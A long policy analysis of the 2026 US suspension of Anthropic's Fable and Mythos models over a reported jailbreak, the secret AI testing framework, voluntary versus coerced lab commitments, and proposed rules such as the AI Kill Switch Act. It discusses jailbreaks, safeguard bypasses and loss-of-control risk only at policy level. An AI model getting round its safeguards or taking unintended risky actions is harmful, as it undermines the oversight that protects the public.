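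These reasons justify keeping the test questions and results secret, but not the rules of the process. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that officials should withhold whatever might help an attacker, but that they have no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. Without that definition and those criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a company passed because its model was safe or because it had connections in the White House.

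Twenty-eight organisations made a similar request on 9 September in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, and accepted that the administration might have to withhold some portions. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source labs. Federal agencies also faced a lawsuit by early September, amid allegations that the administration could use the framework to hide corruption, as Hale reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026).

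Lawmakers objected too. On 14 September, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. A classified briefing would let senators examine the framework without revealing it to attackers, but it would not help a small lab decide whether to take part. The coalition also pointed out that Congress needs to see the framework to write a law based on it.

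Secrecy also affects whether participation is voluntary. A company can hardly consent to terms it hasn't seen. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing might face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. The largest labs are in a better position because officials have explained the terms to them, but they can't point to a published rule if officials later ask for more.

### The terms on which Anthropic got its models back

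Anthropic published four commitments to the government on 30 June, the day Lutnick withdrew the export controls. It promised to give officials early access to new models, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, provide resources for joint research, and work with them and other labs on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing. Anthropic says the commitments combine new proposals with work it was already doing. They go further than the executive order in several ways.

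| | Executive order of 2 June | Anthropic's commitments of 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capability | Those that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security |
| What officials can test | The model | The model and its safeguards |
| Time | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | "Expanded early access", with no number of days |
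| Jailbreaks found after release | Not mentioned | Quick notice of significant ones, and access to the new safeguards for testing |
| Vulnerability clearinghouse | Companies may take part | Anthropic will take part |
| Resources from the lab | Not mentioned | Staff to work alongside government testers, computing power and teams for joint research |

Lutnick described the deal more broadly, as including work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic's list includes testing before a release but doesn't mention working with officials on the release itself. The difference could matter if Anthropic finishes the tests on its next model and officials still want it to delay the release.

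Lutnick also kept his strongest means of enforcement, the right to reconsider his decision and reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Because changed circumstances are enough, he could restrict the models again even if Anthropic kept all its commitments. Fox Business noted that it isn't clear which of Anthropic's assurances persuaded officials to lift the controls.

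Lutnick wrote in a public post that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). This was accurate, since Anthropic then legally needed permission to give foreigners access to the model. But it is hard to reconcile with the White House's claim in July that the government doesn't approve companies' releases.

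### Whether a promise under threat can be voluntary

Several commentators concluded in June that voluntary review was over. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the Anthropic case set the precedent that a lab needs the government's permission to release a frontier model. CEPA, a think tank that works on European and American policy, wrote that the export controls had turned voluntary review into required oversight. Put as an argument, their view goes roughly like this:

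1. The government can take a lab's model off the market within hours.
2. Labs have reason to expect this if they refuse to cooperate.
3. A suspension would cost a lab so much that it can't reasonably refuse.
4. The labs cooperate because of this threat.
5. An agreement that somebody makes because of a threat they can't reasonably defy isn't voluntary.

If all of this is true, the labs' cooperation isn't voluntary, whatever the executive order calls it.

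The June suspension is good evidence of what the government can do in practice, but its legal authority to do it is less certain. Rozenshtein found the authority for the order plausible, while Harvard Law Review called its basis "novel and uncertain". A lab may still fear an order with a doubtful legal basis, because it could lose its customers to a competitor before winning in court.

Officials have also come close to stating the threat openly. At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government had any authority to make the next lab come forward. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June order.

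Cooperating offers only partial protection. The Commerce Department's testers had evaluated Fable before its launch, and the government suspended it anyway. If labs that cooperate can also have their models suspended, the threat of suspension gives them less reason to cooperate. Officials would answer that they suspended Fable because Anthropic refused to pause or fix it when they asked, so a lab's cooperation after a problem appears is what matters.

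A suspension would be expensive for any lab, especially while investors are watching. Thomas and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The government is also a customer, and TechTarget suggests that taking part in the review may be an unofficial requirement for businesses with federal contracts. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that three days after the June order, a separate directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that in August large technology companies were pitching ideas for keeping their government contracts.

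But labs can refuse. Anthropic didn't withdraw Fable when officials first asked, and it wouldn't let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Both refusals did the company serious harm. It survived, but a small company that depends on a single model might not.

The premise that labs cooperate because of the threat is the hardest to defend, because much of the cooperation predates the threat. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in August 2024, almost two years before the suspension. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each welcomed the June order when Trump signed it. Companies often praise a government that has power over them, so these statements alone are weak evidence. The nearly two years of testing are better evidence that the labs considered early access worthwhile.

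The labs objected to other requests. Altman wrote in June that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI accepted a list of customers anyway, most likely under pressure. Anthropic also seems to have added its new classifier under pressure, since it had considered Amazon's jailbreak minor. It might eventually have fixed the weakness anyway, but probably not so quickly or with so much disruption to programmers. Both companies therefore seem to have accepted testing freely but the restrictions under pressure.

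Outsiders can't always tell whether a lab's cooperation is voluntary. *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, by SpeechMap, a project that measures which requests AI models refuse, gives the example of Fable's biology filters. The government may have asked for nothing, found the existing filters good enough, or made a demand that Anthropic already met. The filters would look the same in all three cases. If officials published their requests, people could at least see which restrictions the government had wanted.

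The fifth premise also needs a qualification, because showing that a lab agreed under pressure doesn't show that the government did anything wrong. A factory owner who repairs a dangerous machine because an inspector would otherwise close the factory isn't acting freely, but few people would call the inspector's threat improper. Whether the government acted wrongly depends on whether officials had the legal power they threatened to use and whether they meant to use it for safety. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has raised the question of motive in court, arguing that the Pentagon violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because it wanted to punish Anthropic for being uncooperative. That case doesn't concern the June export controls, for which officials had a safety reason that was at least credible at the time.

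### What the labs asked for

Defenders of the administration can reply that the labs wanted the government involved and kept the final decision for themselves. Anthropic wrote on the day of the suspension that the government should "have the ability to block unsafe deployments". When it got Fable back, it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. OpenAI has also asked for policy from democratic institutions.

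The industry also has some bargaining power, and it influenced the terms. The administration first planned a 90-day review but cut it to 30 days. R Street reports that the president dropped the longer review after industry leaders argued that it would slow American AI compared with China's. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that, before an earlier draft in May, some officials had publicly compared the system they wanted to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that decides which medicines Americans can buy. Both the draft and the final order ruled out such a system.

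Labs may also have a good reason to want a rule that binds them. A lab that delays a model for testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each lab might want to test for longer only if its competitors do too. Anthropic's insistence on equal treatment fits this motive. The company may also hope that strict rules will burden smaller rivals more than itself.

But Anthropic asked for a different kind of power from the one the government used. The company wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", and it complained that the June directive met none of these standards. Anthropic's statement shows that it accepted the government's aim, and perhaps the need for compulsion, but not that it consented to this order.

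The labs kept the final decision in some cases but not others. A lab can legally stay out of the framework, and OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 to everyone in June. Anthropic had no such choice after 5:21pm on 12 June. Even when a lab makes the final decision, it may not have chosen freely, since a person who hands over a wallet at gunpoint also makes the final decision. The reply works best for testing before release, which the labs had accepted before June and had partly shaped themselves. It doesn't explain the approved customer list, which OpenAI accepted but opposed.

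### The September accord and the bills in Congress

In September, six companies signed a negotiated accord at the White House, promising internal controls and outside audits. The terms reported so far include no penalty for a company that misses a deadline.

The accord looks more voluntary than Anthropic's commitments in June, because none of the signatories was waiting for the government to release a suspended model. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei had also urged AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and The Straits Times reports that Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. An audit is a much smaller step than a slowdown, so their three companies may well have been willing to sign without pressure. There is less evidence about what Google, Meta and Nvidia wanted.

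Trump had also played down the danger, writing two weeks before the signing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The companies therefore had little reason to fear that he would impose strict regulation if they refused. But they knew Lutnick could send another letter, and a company that turned down an invitation from the president might reasonably have worried about its next export decision or federal contract. The accord was probably somewhere between a voluntary promise and one made under an unspoken threat, and closer to voluntary for the companies that had already asked for more caution.

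Congress could replace such promises with legal duties. In July Senator Mark Warner proposed requiring the companies with the most powerful models to submit those models to the NSA for testing before release, according to Henrys in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*. Six House members proposed compulsory security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that took a risky action its developer didn't intend. By mid-September no AI bill in the House was close to becoming law.

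Warner's proposal would give the NSA much the same task as the June order does. But a lab that declines the test today can release its model and wait to see how Lutnick reacts, whereas under Warner's proposal it would be breaking the law.

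## What a government can reasonably require of a lab

A law like Warner's would settle whether a lab has to obey a demand, but not whether the demand is fair. Some demands, such as letting government testers try a model before customers get it, are easy for a lab to meet and protect many people. Others would be impossible for any company to meet. Many critics of the June order agreed that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model, and objected only to how it had used that power.

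In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and recommends a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. The comparison is useful because aviation regulators also have to act before they know everything. If an inspector finds a crack in a wing, the regulator may ground every aircraft of that type the same day. But the manufacturer gets to see the crack and learns what repair would end the grounding. It can also expect the regulator to ground a competitor's aircraft for the same kind of crack.

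Brad Carson, who heads Public First, a political group that campaigns for AI safety, asked for something similar. He told CNN that the government may recall dangerous AI models, but called its current approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless", as Gold reports. His complaint and those of Anthropic and the security experts suggest five tests of a reasonable requirement:

1. It rests on evidence the lab can examine.
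2. The lab can meet it.
3. Its burden fits the risk.
4. It applies equally to comparable models.
5. It comes with reasons, a time limit and a review.

### Evidence in an emergency

A lab that sees the evidence against its model can point out mistakes, and it needs the same details to repair a safeguard. In June, Anthropic had to guess at some of those details. It said in a statement on the night of the shutdown that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

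Officials can object that an emergency leaves no time to share evidence. If criminals are already using a jailbreak to attack a bank, they can continue while officials argue with the lab. The evidence may also be secret. If an agency learns from an intercepted message that a foreign army has found a jailbreak, and shows the lab that message, the army may find out and change how it communicates.

When a government needs to act quickly, it can reasonably order a model offline first and show its evidence afterward. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi thought the case against Fable absurd, but he accepts that the White House must be able to demand that a model go offline for a good reason. He would also give officials some deference when they assert an emergency, but argues that somebody must then examine their actual claims.

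Officials also had more time in June than the 90-minute deadline suggests. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report, describes a 24-hour effort by senior officials to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. In that time, officials could have written down the prompts, the model's answers and why they thought them dangerous.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, but a lab rarely needs to know how officials learned of a problem. In the foreign army example, the agency could tell the lab which accounts to close or which technique to block without mentioning the message. Amazon's researchers found the Fable bypass by testing the product, so sharing their prompts and results wouldn't have revealed an intelligence source.

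If even a summary would reveal a source, an outside expert with a security clearance could check the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, could play a similar role by checking how the government identifies covered models. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the labs. But some depend on the Pentagon, which is in a legal dispute with Anthropic. In a case involving Anthropic, officials would do better to choose a centre with another sponsor.

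### Demands that no lab can meet

If officials did insist at first on safeguards that nobody could bypass, they asked for something no lab had achieved. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has also warned that prompt injection, a related kind of attack, may never be fully solved. An impossible demand gives a lab little reason to improve its safeguards, because no improvement will be enough to meet it.

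But society sometimes bans the sale to the public of products that nobody can make safe, such as hand grenades. Amodei himself said in 2023 that "a jailbreak could be life or death". A ban on a sufficiently dangerous model might be right even if no safeguard could ever justify lifting it.

Officials who want to ban a model should argue for the ban openly, by showing that the model would do more harm than good even with the best available safeguards. If they order a repair they know is impossible, they avoid making that argument and the lab wastes weeks attempting the repair. They could instead set measurable requirements, such as that a skilled team fail to find a universal jailbreak in a week, and that the lab contain any serious jailbreak within a day of learning about it.

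### Matching the burden to the risk

A requirement burdens defenders and ordinary users as well as the lab. Camille Stewart Gloster, who runs a cybersecurity advisory firm, said the order interrupted many companies that had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences (quoted by thezvi). Officials should count that lost work among the order's harms.

Officials have good reason to act even when nobody can calculate the risk of a new jailbreak, because the worst case could be far more harmful than any suspension. But they should prefer a measure that is easy to reverse and limited to what worries them. In June, sending code repair requests to a weaker model for a few days would have met both conditions.

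The government should also use a power only for its intended purpose. In his June essay, Amodei proposes letting the government block a model only for unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, or automated research that could speed up the other three. Officials then couldn't use a power meant to prevent catastrophes to punish a lab for a model's political opinions.

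### Equal treatment and the hard case of June

Equal treatment is hard to judge because no two cases are identical. In June, officials sent Anthropic a legal order but sent OpenAI only a request, though they reportedly considered GPT-5.6 as capable as Mythos.

The government had good reasons to handle the two companies differently. Fable was already public, and officials had a report of a way past its safeguards. OpenAI hadn't released GPT-5.6, had shown officials its plans, and agreed to limit the release, so officials didn't need to order it to. It isn't unfair for a government to ask two companies to restrict access and then compel only the one that refuses.

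But officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable from everyone, while they asked OpenAI to start with a small group. It isn't known whether they offered Anthropic a similar list before sending the order. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, and nobody has reported a similar bar at OpenAI. If a foreign engineer was a danger because he could use a model like Mythos, the same concern should have applied at both companies.

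Officials also cited Anthropic's conduct. A senior official said the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A regulator can fairly treat companies differently because of their past conduct, and should inspect a manufacturer more closely if it has hidden a fault. But Anthropic had said publicly that people would probably find jailbreaks, and had told officials its launch date. Its dispute with the Pentagon also made it hard to know what kind of distrust was behind the decision. *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* (thezvi) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

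The results differed less than the methods. The public lost access to Fable for about 18 days and waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 delay is some evidence that officials weren't simply punishing Anthropic, because they held back a competitor's model too. That delay was less disruptive, though, since nobody had built a business on a model that wasn't out yet.

The facts known so far justify treating a released model with a reported bypass more urgently than an unreleased one, but not a rule about foreign employees at only one of the companies. To show that they had applied a single standard, officials would have had to state it in terms that apply to any lab's model, such as how capable the model is, what a bypass exposes and how quickly the lab contains it.

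"Comparable" is hard to define. Amodei's June proposal would require tests for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A lab knows how much a model will use before training ends, and it can't easily dispute the figure. But developers learn to get the same skill from less computing power, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. The NSA's secret benchmarks measure the skill directly, but a lab may not be able to predict its results. Officials could use computing power to decide which models to test, then use the test results to decide which to restrict.

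A small testing centre can't examine every model at once, so officials may reasonably start with the one that worries them most. They can still treat labs equally if they publish the order of priority and examine the other models within weeks.

### Reasons, time limits and review

A few days into the suspension, thezvi reported that prediction markets gave Fable a 12% chance of returning by 19 June, 30% by 26 June and about 55% by 1 July. A hospital or software company that had started to rely on the model had little other information to use in planning.

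A time limit also forces officials to reconsider. Let *h* be the expected harm from leaving a model online for another day and *c* the cost of keeping it offline for that day. A suspension is worthwhile only on days when

*h* > *c*.

Suppose *c* is $5 million a day and officials first estimate *h* at $10 million a day. After three days, tests show that attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and *h* falls to $0.5 million. Each further day offline then causes a net loss of $4.5 million. If the order stays in place for another 15 days because no review is required, the loss is $67.5 million. If the order expires after seven days unless officials renew it, and they don't, the loss is $18 million over the four remaining days.

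Officials could renew the order as often as the evidence supported it, so waiting for it to expire wouldn't help a lab that hadn't fixed the problem. They could give the lab their full reasons and publish a shorter version that leaves out the jailbreak technique.

Export law keeps most of these decisions out of court, which makes review more difficult. Someone other than the official who signed the order could still review it within a few days, such as an interagency panel that includes technical staff. The panel might share the administration's view of a company, so it would be a weaker check than a judge, but it would at least have to explain in writing why it believed the evidence.

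### Eight demands

A government can reasonably require early access to a model. Labs gave government testers this access long before June, and it lets both sides find problems while they are still easy to fix. The testers need a fixed period, such as the 30 days in the executive order, and should tell the lab at the end whether they object. If they don't object, officials should restrict the model later only on the basis of new evidence.

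A government can also reasonably require access to the safeguards, because testing the model without them can't show what the public will be able to do with it. The main risk is that details of the classifiers leak and help attackers. Testers can reduce this risk by attacking the safeguards on the lab's own computers, without taking copies. The lab has to supply the version it will sell, to avoid repeating what happened with GPT-5.5, when OpenAI gave AISI a wrongly configured version.

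Having to report serious jailbreaks promptly is a small burden for a lab as long as the lab and the government agree on what "serious" means. They could use the industry's severity scales to define it once someone independent of the labs checks the scores. Officials would also have to avoid treating each report as grounds for suspension, or labs might stop reporting.

A government can reasonably set deadlines for fixes if it sets separate ones for containing a jailbreak and repairing the safeguard. A lab can close accounts or switch off a function within hours, but it may need weeks to train a classifier and check that it doesn't block too much legitimate work. Anthropic needed less than three weeks for its new classifier. Officials could therefore require labs to contain the most severe jailbreaks within a day and repair the safeguard within a month.

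Nationality checks are poorly suited to a public product. A company with hundreds of millions of users would have to collect and protect a huge number of identity documents, unless it shut everyone out, as Anthropic did in June. Its business customers would also have to check their employees, and Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls for this.

Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, says on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration exempted most of its controls on emerging technology from the rule on foreigners inside the United States because it worried about the effect on American business. The case for nationality checks is stronger when a lab gives a few dozen organisations a model with fewer safeguards, or gives employees access to the weights. Even then, a vetted foreign engineer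 may pose less risk than an unvetted American.

A government can't reasonably require a lab to prove that no jailbreak exists, because failing to find one doesn't prove there are none. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who also makes 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and real attackers may be more skilled than the testers. Officials can reasonably ask how long and how hard a lab has searched for jailbreaks, and how it will respond to the next one.

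Requiring a lab to get government approval for each customer would be unreasonable for a general release. Officials can't judge thousands of companies on their merits, and companies with political connections would have an advantage. Some vetting makes sense for a small early release or a model with fewer safeguards, but the executive order gives no criteria for a "trusted partner". The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. For example, a rule might admit any company that runs a large water system and meets certain security standards. A utility could then check whether it qualified, and officials would no longer have to approve each organisation individually.

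When officials fear an attack but can't yet publish the evidence, they can reasonably require a lab to withdraw a model for a few days, since it may be safer to take it down first and check afterwards. thezvi harshly criticised the Fable order but still thought Anthropic should have taken the model down when officials asked. If officials want to extend a withdrawal, they should show the lab the finding, have someone independent check it, and publish a summary once the danger of copying has passed. The Fable order was defensible on the Friday evening. By the end of the following week, Anthropic's engineers had been to Washington, other models had reproduced the known results, and officials still hadn't given the public a reason to continue the withdrawal.

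### What existing laws require

The European Union already has many of the powers that Washington is debating. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market, including American ones, to test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model with the help of independent experts, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

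The act has better rules than the June order for giving reasons and reviewing decisions. The Commission has to state the grounds for a measure and normally gives the company at least ten working days to respond first. In an urgent case it can act at once, but then it has to hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The urgent route would matter a lot, because ten working days is two weeks and the whole Fable suspension lasted less than three weeks. If the Commission called every jailbreak urgent, companies would lose much of the protection.

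American state laws are less demanding. In his June essay, Amodei describes New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53 as transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass. Such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical safety incidents. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but its law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

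Disclosure rules are easy to meet and apply to every large developer, so they pass most of the five tests. But they might have done little in June, because a jailbreak that hasn't hurt anyone may not count as an incident. A lab can also meet the letter of the rules without serving their purpose. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law while keeping a separate policy of its own. He doubts anyone could specify a risk report that a determined lab couldn't easily game.

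### Who wants what

The administration prefers to decide case by case. A White House official told CNN in June that the administration was working with the labs "to develop shared approaches" to the technology's challenges. A detailed rule written for Fable might be out of date by the time of GPT-6 Astra, while a case-by-case approach lets officials settle a concern in private talks without a formal ban. President Trump has also warned that strict rules could slow American progress and help China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). But a company that can't predict the next decision may slow down too, so his argument also counts against unpredictable orders.

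David Sacks shares the worry about China but defended the suspension. O'Brien reports that on a podcast in June, Sacks blamed Amodei for the government's alarm, saying Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks conceded that there was "some truth" to the warning about the model's capabilities.

Other people opposed the order because they feared it would make American companies less competitive. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that for an administration that wanted to beat China, it was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". He had read an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. The startup founder Quinn Slack feared that the government would keep controlling who gets new models. Hours after officials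 announced the end of the Fable controls, he told a rally of about 50 tech workers that the controls had set "a dangerous precedent", according to Mint's *The Anthropic Fable ban is over*.

OpenAI wants a process it can plan around, and accepted the customer list for GPT-5.6 only as a temporary step. Altman told his staff that the company would work with the government and the rest of the industry on a more sustainable approach.

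Anthropic wants the government to have more power than it used in June, with more rules for using it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, mandatory tests, third-party evaluators inside the labs, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the industry as a whole. Amodei had written in June about blocking a model's deployment, and by November he also wanted officials to be able to stop a lab from training a model or using it internally. He would require "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

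The speed limit would make labs wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. InfoCom reports that Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic plans to try 14 days on its own. Amodei can consistently ask all labs to wait longer than Anthropic will by itself, because a lab that waits alone may fall behind. But a 14-day trial won't show whether a lab can manage a 90-day wait. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment.

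Amodei's plan leaves open the hardest decision, which is what counts as an "unacceptable risk". thezvi supports much of the plan but asks who would audit the risk assessments and what would happen to a lab that failed. He also reports that evaluators inside the labs haven't received the full access of an employee, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. That would make it hard for them to vouch for any safeguard they weren't allowed to examine.

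Some members of Congress think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that Casar calls "too powerful for humans to control". Such a ban would have to apply to every lab, which is fairer than a letter to one, but its burden would be enormous and officials would need a way to tell which models it covered. Amodei rejects even a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Other lawmakers have objected mainly to the administration's methods, and Tucker reports that some attacked its "ad-hoc" strategy in August.

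Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and a spokesperson for Schumer has said that AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto whatever they pass, and that Democrats are unlikely to get enough Republican votes to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats on safety. Meanwhile, Lutnick could include an expiry date and a summary of the evidence in his next letter without a new law.
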